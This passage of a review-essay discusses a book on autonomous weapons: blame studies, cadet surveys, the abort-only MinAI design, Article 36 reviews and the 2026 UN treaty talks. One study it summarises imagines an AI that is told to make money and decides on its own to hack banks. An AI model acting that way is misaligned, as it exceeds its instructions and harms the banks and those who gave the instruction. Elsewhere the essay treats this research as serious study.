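*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) reports three survey studies of how people judge machines. Participants read about a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI deciding whether to launch a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching would risk a child's life, and cancelling would risk a terrorist attack.

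Most respondents (72%) were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, but only 51% were comfortable doing so about the drone. Those who were comfortable held the machines and the pilot to the same standard, and more than 80% said that the missile launch was the right choice. But they assigned blame differently once they learned what the pilot or machine had done. Malle and colleagues suggest that people see a pilot as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command, that can justify a decision, and less readily see a machine this way. The agreement about standards is less impressive than it looks because it excludes nearly half of those asked about the drone.

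In the book's chapter *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) summarise research showing the same overall pattern, in which people hold humans and machines to the same standards but judge their actions differently. They attribute this to people being able to imagine what a human went through in making the decision, and find justifications there, but not being able to do so for a machine. Machines may therefore have to explain their decisions if people are to accept them. Such explanations would make the weapons more acceptable, but would protect people only if they were true.

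The conference draft with the same title reports a different experiment, in which Scheutz and Malle asked 199 people online about a runaway train in a coal mine. Four miners will die unless a repairman, or a repair robot, diverts the train onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Of the participants, 36% called it wrong to sacrifice the one miner and 16% called it wrong to do nothing. On a scale from 0 to 100, they assigned an average blame of 41.6 for acting and 21.5 for not acting. Neither result depended on whether a human or a robot made the decision.

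*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) had found a large difference in an earlier experiment with a very similar story. Participants judged robots more harshly for failing to make the sacrifice and humans more harshly for making it.

| Who decided, in the 2015 experiment | Called the sacrifice wrong | Called doing nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 49% | 15% |
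| Robot | 13% | 30% |

In the later version, the collision with the single miner slows the train, so his death is the means of saving the others, not a side effect. Scheutz and Malle think this may be why the difference disappeared, but they admit that the new wording also emphasized the lives saved more. The order of the questions also mattered. When participants judged the human first, 14% said his inaction was wrong, but 35% did so when they had just judged the robot.

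Results that change this much when a few words change are poor evidence for any general rule about how people judge machines. Research on other subjects is just as mixed. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), one study of driving found that people blamed the automated member of a team less than the human when both made a mistake, while another found that people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in every situation it covered.

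Two other experiments more closely resemble a commander sending out a weapon. Kneer and Christen adapted Sparrow's example into a story in which a general sends an aircraft to bomb a factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, thought the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party tells a second to make money, and the second decides on its own to hack banks. Participants blamed the hacker more than the party who gave the instruction, whether the hacker was a human or an AI. If people judged war in the same way, they would blame the weapon more than the commander who sent it, which is what Danaher fears.

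In all of these experiments, people who were in no danger judged invented events. The mine experiment took about six minutes and paid participants 60 cents. They knew for certain how many people each choice would kill, which soldiers rarely know. None of the experiments studied people whose own town a machine had attacked, and their resentment matters most to Ohlin's argument. The results may be a fair guide to what voters far from a war would think, but not to how soldiers or survivors would react.

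### What cadets and the public accept

In *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, another chapter of the book, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka conclude from a survey that cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy are open to working with autonomous systems under the right conditions. But they warn that reliance on such systems could erode soldiers' moral skills. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) gives detailed figures from what is almost certainly the same survey, which more than 800 cadets answered in 2019.

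Just over half of the cadets (51.7%) were at least somewhat willing to deploy with a robot that could use force by itself in predefined areas, following its program. They were much warier of a robot that needed no human input anywhere. Galliott and Wyatt (2021), in *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes*, describe this robot as able to imitate human decision-making in any environment, set its own tasks and learn from its mistakes, which makes it far more advanced than a ship's automatic gun. They write that a significant majority of cadets would be unwilling to deploy with it, but by their own figures only about 47% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling (41.9% in the navy, 48.2% in the army and 50% in the air force). They may have been counting cadets who were unsure.

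Among the cadets, 75.5% considered loss of human control an important risk, and 59.4% said the same of accountability problems. These future officers, who might one day have to answer for such a weapon, were more worried about what it would do than about who would take the blame. At least 83% thought it important that the weapons might reduce harm to civilians, allies and their own side, but fewer than 12% said the same about reducing harm to the enemy. Enemy soldiers are the victims in Sparrow's example, and few people may argue for their protection when a commander decides how much risk to take.

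Many other people share the cadets' wariness of fully autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. But people who thought AI was beneficial in general were much more willing to support its military uses. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy made little difference to support, except where a machine would kill entirely by itself.

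Some of the opposition also depends on how well the weapons work. Galliott and Wyatt cite a 2016 study by the political scientist Michael Horowitz in which opposition fell from 48% to 27% if the weapons protected American soldiers and were more effective than remote-controlled ones. This complicates Asaro's argument that the law should follow public morality, because many of the people he appeals to seem to object to autonomous weapons only if they expect the weapons to perform worse than the alternatives.

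## The law of war, calls for new rules, and the book's reception

### A weapon that can only call off an attack

If people object to autonomous weapons mainly because they expect them to perform badly, one answer is to give the software a smaller job, as Scholz and Galliott's chapter proposes. Galliott and Scholz (2018) call this minimally-just AI, or MinAI, in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, an earlier and openly available version of the argument. The software can stop an attack on something the law protects, but it can never choose a target.

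People pick the target and give its details to the weapon. As the weapon approaches, its sensors search the area it is about to hit for protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites such as hospitals and schools (whose positions people can store in advance), and signs of surrender, which could include a beacon. The attack goes ahead unless one of these turns up unexpectedly, in which case the weapon aborts the attack and keeps a log for people to review.

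Galliott and Scholz contrast this with "maximally-just" AI, which would make every legal and moral judgement itself. The most advanced attempt they know of is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a prototype program that checks each proposed use of lethal force against the law of war and the rules of engagement. In the example of the ammunition truck beside the market, Arkin's program would have to assess whether the expected harm to the shoppers was excessive. MinAI would not assess that harm, and would abort only if something like an ambulance marked with a red cross pulled up beside the truck.

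They argue that armed forces have a duty to develop the simple system, while the ambitious one is optional and might even be unethical, because complicated rules can conflict and cause fatal errors. They also doubted that AI would soon be good enough for the ambitious system, but those doubts date from 2018 and are now weak evidence. Engineers can still test a short list of prohibitions far more thoroughly than a whole moral code.

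Software that can only cancel attacks also makes less dangerous mistakes. As an invented example, suppose an air force plans 1,000 strikes, five of which would accidentally hit a protected site. The software recognises 80% of protected sites and wrongly reports one in 2% of the other strikes. It would prevent four of the five accidents and cancel about 20 lawful strikes. Soldiers may die because of those cancellations, but a commander can often correct one by ordering a second strike, while the bombing of a hospital is irreversible.

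The protection is narrow, however. Most civilians carry no symbol. One of the authors' examples is a guided bomb that hit a railway bridge just as a passenger train arrived. To prevent that, the software would have to recognise a train, which is not on the list. The weapon also reacts only to what its users did not expect, so it would not stop a commander who knows a hospital is there and attacks it anyway.

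MinAI is also a weak argument for autonomous weapons, although the book places it in the part that makes the case for them. It gives a good reason to put AI in weapons, but no reason to let AI choose whom to kill. A missile whose target a person has chosen is not autonomous under the American definition. O'Connell could accept it, since her rule concerns the decision to kill, not the decision to spare. Galliott and Scholz believe campaigners want a ban on all AI in weapons, which would rule out MinAI, but Human Rights Watch's proposed ban covers only weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

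### Fake symbols and fooled software

An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that the law already forbids this as perfidy, that the Red Cross could confirm which sites are genuine, and that a conspicuous emblem might help surveillance detect the deception. Once planners know that an emblem is fake, it is no longer unexpected, so the weapon would ignore it. This works, but it leaves the hardest judgement to people, who may be wrong about which emblems are fake.

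Someone might also fool the recognition software. In one laboratory test, researchers altered stop signs in small ways that looked like ordinary wear, and a program misread every sign. The same method could keep a weapon from recognizing a real red cross. Galliott and Scholz answer that a second team found no errors when the program had to locate the sign in a scene first, as a weapon's software would. They concede that the subject needs more research. They want governments to share the code and training images openly, so that outsiders can find weaknesses and poorer countries can afford the technology.

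Their last reply is that imperfect protection is still better than none. If an enemy hides a hospital's red cross from the software, the weapon does what an ordinary missile would have done. This argument holds only if people keep checking targets as carefully as before, but a planner who expects the missile to catch her mistakes may make more of them.

### Weapon reviews

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol lets states choose how they review a new weapon, as long as they determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Galliott and Scholz cite the 1987 commentary, under which a state must also review an existing weapon after the way it functions changes. Adding MinAI to an old missile would therefore require a new review.

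Those who review weapons under Article 36 have usually examined technical performance and assumed that people would decide when to use the weapon. Once software makes part of that decision, they have to test the software's choices as well. Galliott and Scholz would also make the ability to recognise protected things a recommended standard, so that reviews could improve weapons as well as exclude the worst.

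The tests are difficult. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) covers AI that helps people choose targets, not autonomous weapons, but the engineering problem is much the same. Engineers can rarely prove how such software will behave, so they rely on simulations and trials, which cover only some of the situations in which it will be used. Data from one war may be a poor guide to the next. A reviewer who has seen a missile recognise clean emblems in daylight knows little about how it will perform in smoke.

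Each state also reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 does not require it to publish the result. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to give these reviews more weight. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), the group objected to draft wording that separated reviews from states' legal obligations, because many states are already legally required to conduct them.

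### Humanitarian arguments for and against a weapon

In their summary of their chapter on humanitarian arguments in arms control, Jevglevskaja and Liivoja observe that people have long used such arguments both to restrict weapons and to defend them. Most people now think chemical weapons inhumane because of the suffering they cause, but defenders once pointed out that gas killed or permanently injured a fairly low proportion of its victims. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs that harm civilians, but their defenders argued that a ban would cause more suffering because the weapons are especially efficient against some targets.

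The risks of autonomous weapons include unlawful harm, easier resort to force, and hacking. The possible benefits include greater accuracy in some settings and munitions that destroy themselves before a civilian can find them. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja want governments to weigh both, and think the benefits could sometimes be large enough to make using such a weapon obligatory.

Their historical examples do not clearly support the defenders' case, because most states went on to ban both chemical weapons and cluster munitions despite claims that they were humane. Campaigners prefer the example of blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 before armies had used them widely. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja answer that early evidence of the lasers' effects on people allowed reliable predictions, whereas the harm from autonomous weapons is still hypothetical.

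This answer depends on which weapons count as autonomous. An earlier version of the summary, The Strategist's *Balancing the lopsided debate on autonomous weapon systems*, mentions that some people include Iron Dome and the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition. Armies have used both for years, so on that broad definition both sides should have plenty of evidence about harms and benefits.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue in *Programmed to Obey* that a more lawful weapon is not necessarily more humane. They accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons might follow the law of war better than soldiers do. But the law permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them. A soldier may spare a frightened conscript who has not yet surrendered, but a weapon that attacks every lawful target within reach will kill him. Such a weapon could therefore kill more people than a platoon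 would, even if it broke fewer rules.

This is a serious difficulty for anyone who compares people and machines only by counting violations. A commander can reduce it by setting stricter limits on a weapon than the law requires. But those limits can cover only the cases for mercy that she foresees, and Shany and Shereshevsky think the freedom to hold back helps keep war humane.

### Transparency, regional norms and principles

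Four other chapters propose safeguards. Barela and Plaw would require robust transparency about autonomous weapons. Krishnan, who likens them to biological weapons, wants transparency to be enforced. If a government had to disclose what its weapons may attack and how often they make mistakes, outsiders could check its Article 36 reviews. The obstacle is that an enemy could use the same information.

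Wyatt and Galliott propose regional norms to limit unintended clashes between increasingly autonomous weapons and to keep those clashes from escalating. For example, two neighbours' patrol drones might meet at sea, and each might treat the other's evasive turn as an attack. A rule about how drones identify themselves and withdraw would help even if neither country gave up any weapons, and neighbours could agree on one without waiting for the United Nations.

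Galliott's chapter on ethical principles has a longer successor. Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, in *Taming the Killer Robot*, list eleven principles, which they adapt from those of civilian technology companies and from five that the US Department of Defense has adopted. Military AI should:

1. have social acceptance and political legitimacy
2. comply with national law
3. work with allies' systems
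4. be justified and explainable
5. operate under human control and accountability
6. have certification that it is safe and secure
7. be ethical by design
8. avoid unjust bias
9. allow military personnel to flourish
10. be sensitive to the environment
11. be ready to malfunction safely

The fifth principle does not require a person in or on the loop when a weapon attacks. Under the last and most concrete principle, a faulty weapon might cut off its own firing controls, shut itself down, or, as MinAI would, abandon any attack on a protected symbol. Galliott and colleagues admit that armed forces would need detailed rules and tests as well as principles. They expect close allies, such as the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, to adopt the principles first. That could raise standards, but allies are the least likely to need Wyatt and Galliott's protection against accidental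 clashes with each other.

They propose the principles instead of a ban, which they think would be too vague to enforce and would drive development into secret programmes. They also trust the armed forces of democracies to test new weapons thoroughly. Human Rights Watch disputes this, arguing that armies are adopting military AI faster than anyone can test it.

The ban that Galliott and colleagues attack is also broader than the main proposals of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants binding rules but says its aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons", only to prevent the use of the most unacceptable. Galliott and colleagues' warning that no single judgment can cover every use of military AI therefore doesn't apply to this proposal, but their doubts about enforcement do, since inspectors might struggle to tell a permitted weapon from a forbidden one that differs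 only in its software.

### Reviews and citations

No law, philosophy or military journal appears to have published a full review of the book, so the main evidence of how scholars have received it is its modest number of citations.

Later work takes up MinAI more clearly than any other idea in the book. In a later article, Galliott and colleagues argue that it should inform the design of every autonomous weapon. They also repeat several of MacIntosh's reasons for using the weapons, including deterrence, speed, spreading guilt and dignity in death. But Galliott edited the book and co-wrote the MinAI chapter, so the article is hardly evidence of independent influence. Other later research cites MacIntosh's chapter and the survey of Australian cadets.

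The contributors clearly matter to the debate, but the collection's importance is harder to show because scholars outside this circle often know the contributors through their other writing. Heller takes McFarland's view of machines as instruments from a separate book and Cummings's idea of certification from a separate article. Shany and Shereshevsky cite a 2014 article that McFarland co-wrote on whether a weapon's developers could be liable for war crimes.

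### The case for a treaty in 2026

Bonnie Docherty, who had sat on the panel about a ban at the 2014 conference, spoke for Human Rights Watch at the UN's expert group on 1 September 2026. In her statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), she urged governments to adopt the group's draft and then negotiate a treaty. Human Rights Watch wants the treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that by their nature lack meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest.

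The draft described human control in practical terms, calling for limits on the type of target and on the time, area and number of attacks. Only a person could change the target or the mission, and people had to be able to deactivate the weapon. These limits are close to those Wood would place on his tank-hunting weapon, and none requires a person to approve each attack. The two sides are therefore closer than their slogans suggest on weapons that attack vehicles and missiles, but they remain far apart on weapons that attack people.

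Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, makes a more sweeping case in *The machines must not choose who dies*, a guest post on the Red Cross's law blog that was not written on the organisation's behalf. Like O'Connell, he holds that a decision to kill requires a conscience. He also makes an argument about inequality that the book's contributors who defend the weapons would need to answer. He says a few rich states can build the weapons, while the people most likely to face them live in countries that cannot. One side could then kill without risking its own soldiers, at least until the technology spread to armed groups, as drones have.

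He also compares autonomous weapons with poison. In his account, the law forbids poison because its users cannot predict or limit whom it kills. The comparison fits weapons whose behaviour their users cannot foresee, but not a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles. Owuamanam would regulate weapons like that gun instead of banning them. For predictable weapons that target people, his case for a ban has to rest on conscience and inequality.

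### The decision in Geneva

The expert group finished its report in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But after Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes, the group removed the draft's references to ethics, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The group also narrowed the text from international law in general to international humanitarian law.

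The narrowing may matter more than it appears to, because Shany and Shereshevsky find some support for a duty of human control in humanitarian law but more in human rights law, which the text no longer covers. The loss of explainability and traceability would also make it harder to build the transparency that Krishnan, Barela and Plaw want.

The report then went to a conference of the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the talks take place. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations on rules to limit machines that kill without human control. According to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report that The News International carried, around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 members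 decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop an agreement.

On 21 November 2026 the conference agreed to spend two more years developing international rules but did not settle whether the rules will be legally binding. Reactions were mixed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a significant achievement but accepted that others might see it less positively. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and activists accused military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

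There is no evidence that the book influenced this decision. The opposition of the United States and Russia fits Galliott's prediction that the major powers would stay outside a blanket treaty, though in Geneva they resisted something milder than a blanket ban. Supporters of a treaty may not need the convention. The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6 in December 2025. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines faced a similar deadlock in the 1990s and wrote their own treaty in 1997, which the United States, Russia and Israel have never joined.
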